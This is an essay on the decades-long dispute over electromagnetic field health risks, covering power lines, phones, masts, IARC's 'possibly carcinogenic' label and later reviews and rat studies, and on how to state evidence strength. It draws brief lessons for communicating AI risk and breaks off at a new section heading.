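# What disputes over electromagnetic field health risks teach about communicating AI risks to the public

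## Radio waves and health: the physics, the dispute and the terms

Every power line, mobile phone and phone mast produces electromagnetic fields, which push and pull on electric charges, including those in the human body. Since 1979 scientists, companies, officials and residents have argued over whether the weak fields people encounter in daily life cause cancer or other illness. Most expert reviewers have concluded that any harm is small or absent. A minority of scientists disagree, and many people who live near a line or a mast have worried throughout. So for more than forty years officials have had to talk to the public about a risk without knowing for certain whether it existed. People who communicate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are now in a similar position, although AI may be far more dangerous than radio waves.

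### Fields, heat and exposure limits

Electromagnetic fields differ mainly in frequency, the number of times they oscillate per second, measured in hertz. Mains electricity and the power-frequency fields around wires and appliances alternate at 50 or 60 hertz. Phones, masts and Wi-Fi use radiofrequency (RF) fields, which run from 100 kilohertz to 300 gigahertz. A phone signal often oscillates about ten million times faster than the mains, and this changes how the field behaves. According to the UK government's guide *Electric and magnetic fields sources and exposure*, the energy of a low-frequency field stays near its source, while at phone frequencies the electric and magnetic parts combine into a wave that carries energy away.

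Neither sort of field can break chemical bonds. Radiation delivers energy in packets called photons, and the energy of each photon rises with frequency. An X-ray photon can knock an electron out of an atom and so damage DNA directly. RF photons carry less energy than those of visible light, as Elwood and Karipidis (2026) explain in *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme*, and physicists therefore call RF "non-ionising". Even at 300 gigahertz, a photon carries about a thousandth of an electronvolt, while breaking a typical chemical bond takes a few electronvolts. A stronger transmitter sends more photons but does not increase the energy of each one. Power-frequency photons carry even less energy. The fields around power lines induce small currents in the body but do not heat tissue, according to Kheifets, Swanson and Kandel in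 *A Case Study on Risk Governance of Electromagnetic Fields* (2009). These fields therefore cannot cause cancer in the way X-rays do, but this leaves open whether some other, slower mechanism exists, and much of the argument has been about that.

RF fields heat tissue by making water molecules rotate and driving charged particles back and forth. These collide with their neighbours, which turns the motion into heat, according to *Guidelines for Limiting Exposure to Electromagnetic Fields (100 kHz to 300 GHz)* (2020). The guidelines come from the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), an independent body of scientists whose limits most countries have written into law. Engineers express the dose as the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power that tissue absorbs from the field, in watts per kilogram. For comparison, an adult body produces about 1 watt per kilogram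 of heat at rest and about 12 when running.

ICNIRP treats a rise of 1°C in core body temperature as the point at which harm could begin. Modelling suggests that a resting, naked adult in a room at 28°C would have to absorb about 6 watts per kilogram of body weight for at least an hour to warm that much. ICNIRP cautiously assumes that 4 watts per kilogram is enough. It divides that figure by 10 to set the limit for trained workers and by 50 for everyone else, because the public includes frail people and cannot be expected to know when to reduce their exposure. A phone warms only the part of the body next to it, so ICNIRP sets separate limits for any 10-gram cube of tissue.

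| SAR in watts per kilogram, up to 6 gigahertz | Level at which harm could begin | Limit for workers | Limit for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body, averaged over 30 minutes | 4 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Head and torso, any 10 grams, over 6 minutes | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Limbs, any 10 grams, over 6 minutes | 40 | 20 | 4 |

Before ICNIRP counts a reported effect as evidence, it generally requires independent confirmation, studies of sufficient quality and consistency with current scientific understanding. It applied these criteria to reports of effects without heating and still set limits that protect against heating and, at the lowest frequencies, nerve stimulation. To someone who fears a slow effect from everyday exposures, these limits address a different risk, and Kheifets, Swanson and colleagues (2010) observe in *Risk Governance for Mobile Phones, Power Lines, and Other EMF Technologies*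 that the public often sees them this way.

### The phone at the ear and the mast on the roof

A base station, or phone mast, is the fixed antenna to which a mobile phone connects. According to ICNIRP's *Base stations* page, it typically transmits at 10 to 50 watts, many times the output of a handset. But the intensity falls with the square of the distance. Fifty watts spread evenly over a sphere 50 metres in radius comes to less than two thousandths of a watt per square metre. Real antennas concentrate their power in a beam, but even a beam fifty times as intense would deliver under a tenth of a watt per square metre. ICNIRP allows the public 4 watts per square metre at 800 megahertz and 10 above 2 gigahertz. *In‐Situ Measurements of Radiofrequency Electromagnetic Fields Measurements Around 5G Macro Base Stations* (Calderon, Addison and Peyman, 2025) reports readings near 56 British 5G masts,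 with a worst-case extrapolated exposure of 5% of the public reference levels.

A handset, by contrast, is a couple of centimetres from the brain during a call. Roser, Schoeni and colleagues (2015), in *Development of an RF-EMF Exposure Surrogate for Epidemiologic Research*, estimated that 98.4% of the RF dose to the brains of a group of Swiss adolescents came from sources close to the body, nearly all of it from calls on second-generation phones. Tanzania's communications regulator, TCRA, gives the public a rule of thumb in *Frequently asked questions on RF EMF radiation* that a phone generally exposes its user to more than 1,000 times as much RF radiation as a mast does.

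These comparisons hold for someone who makes calls with the phone at the ear. A mast exposes the whole body, all day, whether or not the person owns a phone. *Design of an Integrated Platform for Mapping Residential Exposure to Rf-Emf Sources* models exposure across a whole population, and attributes under 1% of the total in one Paris district to phones and most of it to indoor sources. For the ordinary caller, though, the handset is still the main source. A phone raises its power when the connection is poor, as ICNIRP's *Mobile phones* page explains, so residents who keep a mast out of their neighbourhood may increase the dose to their own heads.

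### Hazard, risk, and claims that miss in either direction

A hazard is something that can cause harm. A risk is how likely and how severe the harm is at the exposure people actually have. If magnetic fields from power lines can cause childhood leukaemia, they are a hazard. But the suspect exposures are at the top of the normal range and few children have them, so Kheifets and colleagues estimate that the fields would cause only a few percent of cases. They also estimate that the added risk for an exposed child could be about 1 in 20,000 a year, which approaches the level at which regulators act on other hazards. An official can therefore truthfully call the public-health risk minor, while a parent living beside a power line has a fair reason to ask about it.

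A claim overstates or understates a risk when it puts the risk clearly above or below what the evidence available at the time supports. Kheifets and colleagues give examples of both. Campaigners overstated the risk when they held up a single experiment with a positive result and ignored the many that had found no effect. Others sometimes treated a lack of evidence as evidence of safety, declaring that children were no more sensitive to RF fields than adults when hardly anyone had studied children. Researchers have since studied brain tumours in young phone users in 14 countries and found no increased risk, but the earlier assurance was still unjustified when people gave it.

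### Power lines: from Denver to the present

Soviet researchers reported ill health among high-voltage workers in the 1960s, but Western scientists largely discounted it. The main dispute began with a Denver study, *Electrical wiring configurations and childhood cancer* (Wertheimer and Leeper, 1979). It classified children's birth and death addresses by the electrical wiring outside, without measuring fields. A home counted as "high-current" if it was, for example, within 40 metres of thick distribution lines or within 20 metres of high-tension wires. Children who had died of cancer had lived in such homes more often than other children.

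A second Denver study, led by David Savitz in the 1980s, made the finding harder to dismiss but also harder to explain. The type of wiring tracked cancer more closely than the measured magnetic fields did. Kaune, Dovan and colleagues (2002), in *Study of High- and Low-Current-Configuration Homes*, call this peculiar, since the wiring codes were only a stand-in for the fields. Wiring may have reflected years of exposure better than a single measurement could, or it may have been linked to something else about the neighborhoods, such as income or how often families moved.

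Paul Brodeur, a staff writer at *The New Yorker* who had earlier exposed the asbestos industry, brought the matter to a national audience in 1989 with three articles in the magazine in June and a book, *Currents of Death*, later that year. He argued that the fields were making people ill and that industry and officials were hiding it. The evidence at the time, which consisted of fairly weak population studies and laboratory results that did not hold up well, did not support these claims. But the cover-up story found an audience, partly because official replies had sounded so dismissive. Also in 1989, a background paper for the US Congress recommended "prudent avoidance", meaning low-cost steps to reduce exposure while the science remained unsettled.

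Congress set up a large research programme in 1992, and several official reviews followed. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported in 1997 that it found no conclusive and consistent evidence that fields in the home cause cancer, though it accepted the statistical link between wiring and childhood leukaemia. In 1998 a working group of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, a federal research agency, called the fields "possibly carcinogenic", but in 1999 the institute recommended only what it called passive regulation. This must have looked like a contradiction to a layperson. The difference between hazard and risk explains much of it. The working group was assessing hazard, which is whether the fields could cause cancer at all, while the regulators were assessing risk, which is whether the likely harm justified rules.

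The strongest evidence for a link came in 2000, when *A pooled analysis of magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia*, by Ahlbom, Day and colleagues, combined the individual records of nine studies. It found essentially no added risk for the 99.2% of children exposed to less than 0.4 microtesla. The remaining children had twice the risk of leukaemia (relative risk 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.27 to 3.13), an estimate based on 44 children with leukaemia and 62 without. The next year, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified power-frequency magnetic fields as "possibly carcinogenic".

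Since then the link has weakened. *Pooled analysis of recent studies of magnetic fields and childhood leukemia* (Amoon and colleagues, 2021) combined four newer studies with almost 25,000 cases and found an odds ratio of 1.01 at 0.4 microtesla or more, where 1 means no difference. *Childhood cancer research in Oxford II* describes a similar decline in Britain, from a significant excess of leukaemia near high-voltage lines in the 1960s and 1970s to none in recent decades. A direct effect of the fields should not weaken over time. The decline fits better with flaws in the older studies, or with some feature of life near power lines that has since changed, though nobody has identified one.

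The link between magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia appears weaker than it once did, but the question is still open. A 2022 meta-analysis of old and new studies, discussed by the Australian radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, found an odds ratio of 1.37 above 0.4 microtesla, with lower risks in the studies after 2000. *Proximity to overhead power lines and childhood leukaemia* (2018) reports no material link with distance overall. It does report a small, imprecise excess within 50 metres of the largest lines, which strong magnetic fields did not explain. A 2024 draft opinion from SCHEER, the European Commission's scientific committee on health and environmental risks, described "weak to moderate weight of evidence" from population studies of childhood leukaemia, as quoted by EMFs.info. The final version, *Potential health effects of exposure to electromagnetic fields (EMF)* (2024),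 found that the European public's exposure remains below the recommended limits. BBEMG (2024) reports that Swedish authorities still advise limiting exposure in general.

### Handsets, masts and 5G

Unlike the alarm over power lines, which started with data, the alarm over mobile phones started with a lawsuit. In 1992 a Florida widower, David Reynard, sued over the brain tumour that had killed his wife, blaming her phone, and in January 1993 he told his story on the television programme *Larry King Live*. Neither this suit nor the ones that followed succeeded, but Kheifets and colleagues say the case set off fear around the world. The industry responded in 1993 by funding a research programme under the scientist George Carlo. When the funding stopped in 2001, Carlo accused the industry of covering up troubling results. Companies had created a lasting problem for themselves. If they funded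 no research, they seemed not to care about safety, and if they funded it, critics assumed they had bought the results.

Many masts were built during the 1990s, and people in several countries campaigned against them. In the United States, federal law stopped local authorities from considering the environmental effects of a mast's RF fields if the mast met federal limits, so local hearings could not take residents' main fear into account. Governments elsewhere regulated where masts could go and paid less attention to handsets, although handsets could contribute far more to a person's exposure. Kheifets and colleagues attribute this partly to officials reacting to public concern and partly to masts being easier to regulate. In 2000 Britain's Stewart report recommended a precautionary approach, and from 2001 manufacturers published the SAR of their phones.

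Public worry has returned with each new generation of network, and in 2020 arsonists in Britain set fire to phone masts. 5G can use higher frequencies than earlier networks, which is less alarming than it sounds because higher frequencies penetrate the body less. At 6 gigahertz, 86% of the power stays within 8 millimetres of the surface, and at 300 gigahertz within 0.2 millimetres. Brain cancer is the most studied illness, and Elwood and Karipidis report that reviews for the World Health Organization (WHO) found no increased risk from phones. Both served on the review team for human cancer studies, and Karipidis belongs to ICNIRP. IARC has classified RF fields as "possibly carcinogenic" since 2011, and the US government began a new review in 2026.

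### Two accounts of how the authorities behaved

Kheifets and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the management of the power-frequency risk had "certainly not been perfect" but could be "largely considered a success". In the journal article a year later, they wrote instead of "many successful features". Their criticism falls mostly on the early years, when senior scientists treated the matter as theirs to settle and paid little attention to lay concerns or dissenting colleagues. Official reports repeated phrases such as "no conclusive evidence", which were accurate but sounded dismissive to many people. Officials also responded to exaggerated alarm by slanting their own presentation towards reassurance. At hearings over new power lines, where each side had reason to state its case as strongly as possible, many of the scientists who sat on review panels stayed away, leaving people with simpler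 views to speak.

On this account, things improved later, as better studies narrowed the suspected harm to one rare disease. From about 2001, officials focused less on containing the issue and more on finding a measured response that suited both the evidence and the public's concern. Some jurisdictions adopted low-cost ways of reducing exposure and involved residents in decisions, and companies could still build and upgrade power lines. Kheifets and colleagues conclude from this history that exaggerated reassurance is counterproductive even when well meant.

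The lesson is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody compared places that reassured the public with places that listened to it. The claim that California's measures softened opposition to new lines is hedged with "may be". According to the same article, most industrial countries were building few lines at the time, so opponents had few projects to delay. One of the article's writers, John Swanson, worked for National Grid, which runs Britain's high-voltage network.

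Paul Héroux (2025) of McGill University charges in *Building the gulf of opinions on the health and biological effects of electromagnetic radiation* that industry took control of the debate and limited it to heat. Héroux once worked in the research arm of an electrical utility and now belongs to a commission of scientists critical of the official limits. He recalls the physicist Robert Adair telling a conference in 1991 that weak power-frequency fields could not affect cells. Adair had reasoned that walking through the Earth's magnetic field induces as strong an electric field in the body as a 4-microtesla mains field does. Héroux objects that the field induced by walking is nearly constant, while the mains field reverses many times a second. In 1994 his team found a strong association between pulsed fields and lung cancer in utility workers. The utility had paid 3 million dollars for the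 study, but it refused a further 50,000 dollars for follow-up work and demanded the data back. Héroux also describes industry pressure on Henry Lai, who had reported DNA damage in rats, including calls for Lai's university to dismiss him.

This is one participant's memory of hand-picked episodes, and parts of it could also support the other side. Héroux acknowledges that, according to later work, the dosimeters in the lung cancer study may have picked up the workers' walkie-talkies. Pressure on a researcher also doesn't show that the researcher was right. But people on the other side of the argument lend support to the charge of influence. Elwood and Karipidis accept that industry-funded studies are less likely to show risks. Kheifets and colleagues say that people have understated the evidence by, among other things, arguing that crude energy considerations make any effect impossible, which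 is close to Héroux's complaint about Adair. They attribute the overconfident assurance the public heard mostly to the caution of an established profession, while Héroux attributes it to commercial interest.

### What "AI risk" covers

AI risk means any harm from AI systems, from frauds that criminals already commit with them to possible future harms such as a loss of human control. People can count some of these harms today but have never seen others happen, so it is easy to overstate or understate the risk. Nobody can now show that AI is certain to escape human control. But saying there is nothing to worry about because it has never happened repeats the mistake of those who said phones were safe for children without having studied any children. Developers have a financial interest in keeping the public calm, much as utilities did, and campaigners can be as tempted as opponents of power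 lines to cite the single most frightening result. Decades of measurement have mostly lowered estimates of how much harm radio waves could cause. AI has no comparable record, and the systems change within months, so a communicator cannot assume that the calmer statement is the safer one.

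## Grading the evidence and stating its strength: the case of radio waves

To judge whether a statement about a risk is too strong or too weak, we need to know how good the evidence is. A communicator has to grade the evidence first and then find words that convey the grade. IARC, the WHO's cancer research agency, tried to do both for radiofrequency (RF) fields on 31 May 2011, when it announced that they were "possibly carcinogenic to humans". The grading followed published rules and was defensible, but the wording misled many people. The label still stands fifteen years later.

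### How IARC reached Group 2B

IARC (2011) brought 31 scientists from 14 countries to Lyon for eight days. They separately reviewed the evidence on workers exposed to radar and microwaves, members of the public exposed to broadcast and phone transmitters, and people who use wireless phones. For the first two groups they judged the evidence "inadequate", meaning that the studies were too poor, too small or too inconsistent to support a conclusion either way. For phone users they judged it "limited" for glioma, which accounts for about two-thirds of brain cancers, and for acoustic neuroma, a usually benign tumour of the hearing nerve.

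Here, "limited" means that researchers have observed a link and the working group finds a causal explanation credible, but the group cannot rule out chance, bias or confounding with reasonable confidence. (Confounding means that a third factor goes along with both the exposure and the disease.) The group also judged the animal evidence limited. IARC's rules largely determine the label from these grades.

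| Group, under the 2011 rules | Label | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic | Sufficient in humans |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Limited in humans, sufficient in animals |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Limited in humans, less than sufficient in animals |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Inadequate in humans, inadequate or limited in animals |
| 4 | Probably not carcinogenic | Evidence suggesting lack of cancer in both |

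The table does not show how much cancer an agent causes. IARC's rules state that "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative significance, and *Possible relationship between use of mobile phones and the risk of cancer* (2011), its set of questions and answers, explains that "limited" evidence implies nothing about the size of the risk. In 2019 IARC added the word "hazard" to the title of its monograph series to make this clearer, according to BBEMG's *Hazard classification of IARC*. But the 2011 press release had obscured the point. The same sentence that said the group had not quantified the risk also reported that one study had found a 40% higher risk of glioma among the heaviest users, a figure readers could take as the size of the risk.

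The label has lasted partly because IARC has not reviewed the evidence again. According to *IARC Again Asked to Review RF Cancer Risk, Just Not Right Away* (2024), in the American newsletter Microwave News, IARC's advisers gave RF fields high priority for a new review in 2019, but no review followed. The advisers gave RF fields high priority again in 2024, but recommended waiting until at least late 2027. IARC's director had wanted to see the results of rat experiments in Japan and Korea first, and those came out in January 2026. In July, IARC (2026) announced a meeting on lead and cadmium for October 2027. It has set no date for RF fields.

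### The study behind the 40%

The figure comes from Interphone, which IARC coordinated in 13 countries. *Brain tumour risk in relation to mobile telephone use* (INTERPHONE Study Group, 2010) compared 2,708 people who had glioma with 2,972 similar people who did not, all aged 30 to 59. Interviewers asked both groups about their past mobile phone use. The researchers ranked regular users by total call time and divided them into tenths. The top tenth had spent at least 1,640 hours on calls, about half an hour a day for ten years.

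Among the glioma patients, 210 were in this top tenth and 1,042 had never been regular users. Among the people without glioma, the figures were 154 and 1,078. Dividing 210/1,042 by 154/1,078 gives an odds ratio of 1.41. The study's matched and adjusted analysis gives 1.40, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.89. Because glioma is rare, the odds ratio is nearly the same as the relative risk, which is where the "40% higher" figure comes from.

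The rest of the data make this hard to interpret. People in the tenth just below, with 735 to 1,640 hours of phone use, had an odds ratio of 0.71. Regular users as a whole had 0.81, which would mean that phones protect the brain, and hardly anyone believes that. Uneven participation is a likelier explanation. Only 53% of the people invited for comparison took part, against 64% of the glioma patients. If people without phones were more inclined to refuse, the comparison group would contain too many phone users, and phones would look protective. A bias that can lower the odds ratio to 0.81 is about half as large as the effect in dispute.

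Some people in the top tenth also reported implausible amounts of use. The highest odds ratio, 3.77, was for heavy callers who had started only one to four years before, and it is based on 23 patients and 8 people without glioma. To reach the top tenth that quickly, they would have had to average more than an hour a day. Cancers usually take longer than four years to develop, so faulty memory explains this result better than radiation does.

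Some evidence did point to a causal link, which helps explain why the working group found one credible. Among the heaviest callers, the odds ratio was 1.87 for tumours in the temporal lobe, the part of the brain nearest the ear. It was 1.96 for people who reported holding the phone on the same side as the tumour and 1.25 for those who reported using the opposite side. A real effect would produce this pattern, but so would patients who knew where their tumour was and mistakenly remembered favouring that ear.

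The Interphone researchers concluded that bias and error prevented a causal interpretation. IARC's 2010 press release, *Interphone study reports on mobile phone use and brain cancer risk*, quoted the agency's director as saying that the data did not establish an increased risk. A year later IARC called RF fields possibly carcinogenic, relying partly on the same data. The two statements are compatible, because a risk can be possible without being established. But it must have looked to most newspaper readers as though the scientists had changed their minds.

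### From 40% to three in 100,000

How much a 40% increase would add to a person's risk depends on how common the disease is. A Norwegian registry study, *Stable glioma incidence and increased patient survival over the past two decades*, counted 7,048 new gliomas between 2002 and 2021, or 7.4 per 100,000 people a year. If heavy callers had a 40% higher risk, their rate would be about 10.4, which is three extra gliomas a year for every 100,000 heavy callers. The same calculation for the confidence interval gives a range of 0.2 to 6.6 extra gliomas.

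So a communicator could report the same finding in two ways:

- People who use their phones heavily are 40% more likely to get brain cancer.
- If phones are the cause, about ten in every 100,000 heavy callers get a glioma each year instead of about seven.

Both statements describe the odds ratio accurately, provided the first also includes an "if", but they leave very different impressions. Someone who reads only the first may well think the danger is large, because it omits how rare the disease is.

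The absolute figure can mislead in the other direction. Three in 100,000 is small partly because it covers only one year. Over forty years, the same yearly excess would come to about 120 in 100,000, or roughly one heavy caller in 850. A country with ten million heavy callers would have 300 extra cases a year of an often fatal disease, which a health ministry could not ignore. The estimate is also rough, because the Norwegian rate covers all ages while Interphone studied people under 60, and the most common type of glioma mostly occurs at older ages. A fair statement therefore gives the starting rate, the period and the number of people concerned.

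### What the WHO's reviewers found

The evidence has grown much since 2011. To prepare its first full assessment of RF fields since 1993, the WHO asked more than 300 specialists which health outcomes mattered most, then commissioned systematic reviews of those outcomes. In a systematic review, researchers fix their methods in advance, collect every study that qualifies and rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Twelve reviews came out between 2023 and 2025. *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses for the WHO assessment of health effects* (Verbeek, Zeeb and colleagues, 2025) summarizes them. A review of heat-related effects, the one kind of harm that everybody accepts, was never finished because its plan did not pass peer review in time.

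*The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues, 2024) is the main review of cancer in people. It combined 63 articles covering participants from 22 countries. Mobile phone users had a relative risk of glioma of 1.01, with a confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.13. The risk did not rise with years of use, total call time or number of calls. Leaving out one especially influential study lowered the relative risk to 0.96. The reviewers concluded with moderate certainty that phones likely do not increase the risk of brain tumours.

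They also checked the result against cancer registries. If phones had raised the risk of glioma by more than half after ten years of use, the number of cases would have climbed visibly in countries where nearly everyone now has a phone, but it has not. A 40% increase in risk confined to a tenth of the population, however, would raise the national rate by only 4%, which changes in diagnosis could easily hide. Registries therefore rule out a large effect on ordinary users but provide much weaker evidence about a modest effect on the heaviest callers.

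The evidence on masts is more limited. Karipidis and colleagues have moderate certainty that exposure from fixed transmitters does not increase the risk of childhood leukaemia, and low certainty that the same is true for childhood brain tumours. They found no eligible studies in adults of the tumours they considered most important.

By contrast, Mevissen, Ducray and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 animal studies in *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies* and reported high certainty that RF fields increase the incidence of glioma and malignant schwannoma of the heart, a cancer of the cells that sheathe nerves, in male rats. Both ratings rest on positive results in two long-term experiments, and neither tumour became steadily more common as the dose rose. They warn that applying the results to people is particularly complex.

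They had planned to combine results mainly by using relative risk, but decided that the experiments differed too much to be pooled. According to Verbeek and colleagues, they instead counted an effect as real if two studies had found it, and disregarded studies that had not. Long discussions with the journal's editors and peer reviewers did not change the conclusion. Disregarding the negative studies is a serious weakness, because with enough studies and types of tumour, two positive results will sometimes occur by chance, and there is no way to tell when that has happened without looking at the negative ones.

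Reassuring summaries leave out the finding on male fertility more often than any other. Verbeek and colleagues report high-certainty evidence from animal experiments that radio waves have a large harmful effect on male fertility and little or no effect on litter size. There were few studies in people, and the certainty of their evidence was very low. BERENIS, the Swiss government's expert group on electromagnetic fields, has only moderate confidence in the animal finding, according to its *Assessment of WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of RF-EMF* (2025). It suggests that results from experiments may be more mixed because the exposures were longer and stronger than those most people receive. This evidence doesn't show that phones make men infertile, but summaries that report "no evidence of any effect" understate it.

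### The rats of 2018 and the repeats of 2026

The animal review relies heavily on a single project by the National Toxicology Program (NTP), a US federal body that tests substances for toxicity. The project took about ten years and cost 30 million dollars, according to NTP's *Cell Phone Radio Frequency Radiation*. Rats absorbed 1.5 to 6 watts per kilogram over their whole bodies for two years, beginning before birth. The highest dose is 75 times ICNIRP's whole-body limit for the public. In 2018 the NTP reported "clear evidence", its highest rating, of a link with heart schwannomas in male rats, and "some evidence" for gliomas. About 2% of the rats had heart tumours at a lower exposure and 5 to 6% at a higher one. The results in female rats and in mice were unclear.

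The exposed males also lived longer: between 50% and 62% of them survived to the end of the study, against 28% of the unexposed males. The NTP thinks less kidney disease may explain this. Their longer survival complicates the cancer result, because tumours become more common with age and the exposed rats had more time to develop them.

Teams in Japan and Korea then repeated part of the experiment with the same strain of rat and the same kind of signal. Each team exposed 70 rats, kept 70 in the same equipment with the signal off, and kept 70 in ordinary cages. They used one dose, 4 watts per kilogram, for just over 18 hours a day. In January 2026 both reported no significant increase in any tumour and no DNA damage. The Australian regulator's commentary, *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026), praises the methods and argues that the results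 would now change the conclusion even under Mevissen's approach. Karipidis works for the regulator, so it is not an independent critic of the animal review.

In July, three members of the International Commission on the Biological Effects of Electromagnetic Fields (ICBE-EMF), a group critical of official limits, objected. Ron Melnick, Joel Moskowitz and Héroux argue that a single dose and reduced statistical power biased the repeats towards finding nothing (quoted in Microwave News, *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project*, 2026). The Japanese team had planned a group at 6 watts per kilogram but dropped it, according to an earlier report in the newsletter, *NTP Lite* (2026).

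The objection about numbers applies more to each study alone than to the two combined. If RF fields gave heart tumours to 5 or 6% of rats, as at the NTP's higher exposure, and unexposed rats never got them, about four of each team's 70 exposed rats would have a tumour. Chance alone would put all four in the exposed group about 6 times in 100, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance of 5 in 100. So either team could have reproduced the NTP's result exactly and still reported no significant increase. But the teams had originally planned to combine their data. Eight tumours among 140 exposed rats and none among 140 others would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. A pooled analysis would be a reasonable test for an effect as large as the one the NTP saw, but a weak one for a much smaller effect.

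The objection to the single dose is less convincing. Three doses would have let the teams look for a trend, but the Australian regulator argues that 6 watts per kilogram warms a rat's core by more than 1°C, so a tumour at that dose might come from heat, which the exposure limits already guard against. The repeat studies considerably weaken the 2018 finding but do not refute it. The regulator's headline, that RF exposure "does not cause cancer in rats", is too strong, because the regulator concedes in the text that 70 animals per group may be too few to detect small increases in rare tumours.

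### The quarrel over methods

ICBE-EMF had already criticized the WHO reviews as a whole in *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025), which argues that most of them pooled too few studies, left out relevant ones and averaged results that differed too much to combine. It concludes that the reviews cannot serve as proof that phones are safe, and that regulators should lower the exposure limits because of the animal findings on cancer and reproduction.

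BERENIS published its own assessment two months later and accepted much of the criticism. It agrees that the rating method, which came from clinical medicine, where researchers test whether a treatment works, fits environmental hazards poorly. It also thinks the reviewers' handling of biased studies may have influenced their conclusions, and it calls the evidence "too ambivalent" for firm conclusions about human health. Yet it sees hardly any sign of substantial harm to healthy people, and takes this to suggest that existing rules are adequately cautious.

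The critique is right that weak studies cannot prove safety, but it does not hold the alarming reviews to the same standard. If poor primary studies undermine a review that found no harm, they also undermine one that found harm, and the animal cancer review departed from its own plan. The official side does something similar when it treats Mevissen's method as disqualifying and passes quickly over the fertility findings. Both sides grade evidence partly by what it concludes. A communicator can guard against this by asking whether a study would have drawn the same criticism if it had found the opposite.

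### "No evidence of harm" and "evidence of no harm"

Officials have often said there is "no evidence of harm" both when nobody has looked properly and when many studies, with methods good enough to find a harm of a given size, have found none. IARC's definitions separate these cases. Evidence is "inadequate" when studies are missing or too weak to settle anything. "Evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity" requires several sound studies that agree with one another, cover the full range of exposures people encounter, follow people for long enough, and estimate relative risks close to 1.0 with narrow confidence intervals. Even then, IARC says, nobody can exclude a very small risk.

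Evidence of no harm therefore applies only to harms above some size. The findings on radio waves fall at several points between the two extremes.

| Question | Evidence | What it supports saying |
|---|---|---|
| Do phones cause glioma in adults? | 63 articles on several tumours and exposures; moderate certainty of no increase | A large increase for ordinary users is very unlikely; a small one among the heaviest callers remains possible |
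| Do masts cause brain tumours in adults? | No eligible studies | Nobody knows directly; exposure from masts is far weaker than from a phone at the ear |
| Do RF fields cause heart tumours in male rats? | High certainty according to Mevissen and colleagues; two negative repeats since | Disputed, and less likely than in 2018 |
| Do RF fields harm male fertility? | High or moderate certainty in animals; very low in humans | A harm in animals at strong exposures; almost nothing reliable about people |

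Similarly, a company's statement that its tests of an AI system found nothing dangerous means little until the company explains what dangers the tests could have detected.

### What readers make of the words

People misread the standard terms. *Do People Understand IARC's 2B Categorization of RF Fields From Cell Phones?* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Repacholi, 2014) reports an online survey that showed IARC's announcement to members of the public. Most respondents misunderstood both the phrase "possibly carcinogenic" and the description of the increased risk, and they greatly overestimated the possible size of the risk. One survey cannot show how every audience reacts, and the three researchers were not neutral about the label, since Repacholi had earlier led the WHO's work on electromagnetic fields. But the result is unsurprising, because "possibly" grades the evidence in IARC's technical vocabulary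 and suggests likelihood in ordinary speech.

The reviewers' own phrases have a similar problem. When certainty is moderate, Karipidis and colleagues write that an exposure "likely does not increase" a risk, and when certainty is low, they write that it "may not increase" the risk. Specialists know that "may not" marks a lower grade of evidence, but other readers could easily take it as a hint that the exposure may increase the risk.

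Officials sometimes leave uncertainty out because they fear that people will trust them less if they admit it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants saw figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, either alone or with a numerical range or a verbal remark that the true figure might be higher or lower. Readers noticed the uncertainty in both forms. Their trust in the figure and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words.

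This supports giving a range wherever there is one. It helps less with RF fields, because those experiments concerned figures whose exact value was uncertain, while the dispute about phones is over whether there is any effect at all. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) came closer to that situation in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*. They told people that eye protection reduced the risk of infection and varied how they described the quality of the evidence. People who were told the quality was low trusted the information less than people who were told it was high. Lower trust is the correct response to weak evidence, and communicators who want the public to tell strong evidence from weak have to accept it, even if they find it discouraging.

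### A procedure

These cases suggest an order of work for anyone who has to state how strong the evidence on a risk is.

1. Name one exposure and one outcome. "Phones and glioma" has an answer, while "radiation and health" has dozens.
2. Find out how hard researchers have looked, and work out the smallest effect they would have noticed. If they would have missed an effect big enough to matter, do not write "no evidence of harm" without adding so.
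3. Report the rating, who gave it, and any competent reviewer who disagrees, with the reason. Apply the same criticisms to reassuring and alarming studies.
4. Convert a relative increase into cases per 100,000 people over a stated period, next to the starting rate, and give the range.
5. Keep the strength of the evidence and the size of the risk in separate sentences, and explain any official label that readers will meet elsewhere.
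6. Ask lay readers what they think the statement means, including how many people they think the risk affects, and rewrite it if they are far off.
7. Date the statement and say what result would change it.

For mobile phones and brain cancer, a statement written this way might read:

Studies from 22 countries have found no increase in brain cancer among mobile phone users, and the WHO's reviewers have moderate confidence in that result. They cannot exclude a small increase among people who spend the most time on calls. One large study did find an increase in that group, though its data had serious flaws. If the increase were real, about ten in every 100,000 of these heavy callers would develop a glioma each year, instead of about seven. The WHO's cancer agency has called radio waves "possibly carcinogenic" since 2011. That label describes the strength of the evidence at the time, not the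 size of the risk. This assessment, made in December 2026, could change if a well-conducted study measured heavy callers' phone use directly instead of relying on memory.

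## Deciding how far the comparison with AI holds

A lesson from the radio-wave disputes applies to AI only if the conditions that made it true for radio waves also hold for AI. It is a mistake to declare any technology safe before anyone has studied its risks, so that lesson applies to AI. Estimates of harm from radio waves have mostly fallen, but that doesn't justify reassuring people about AI.

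### Sorting claims about AI by their evidence

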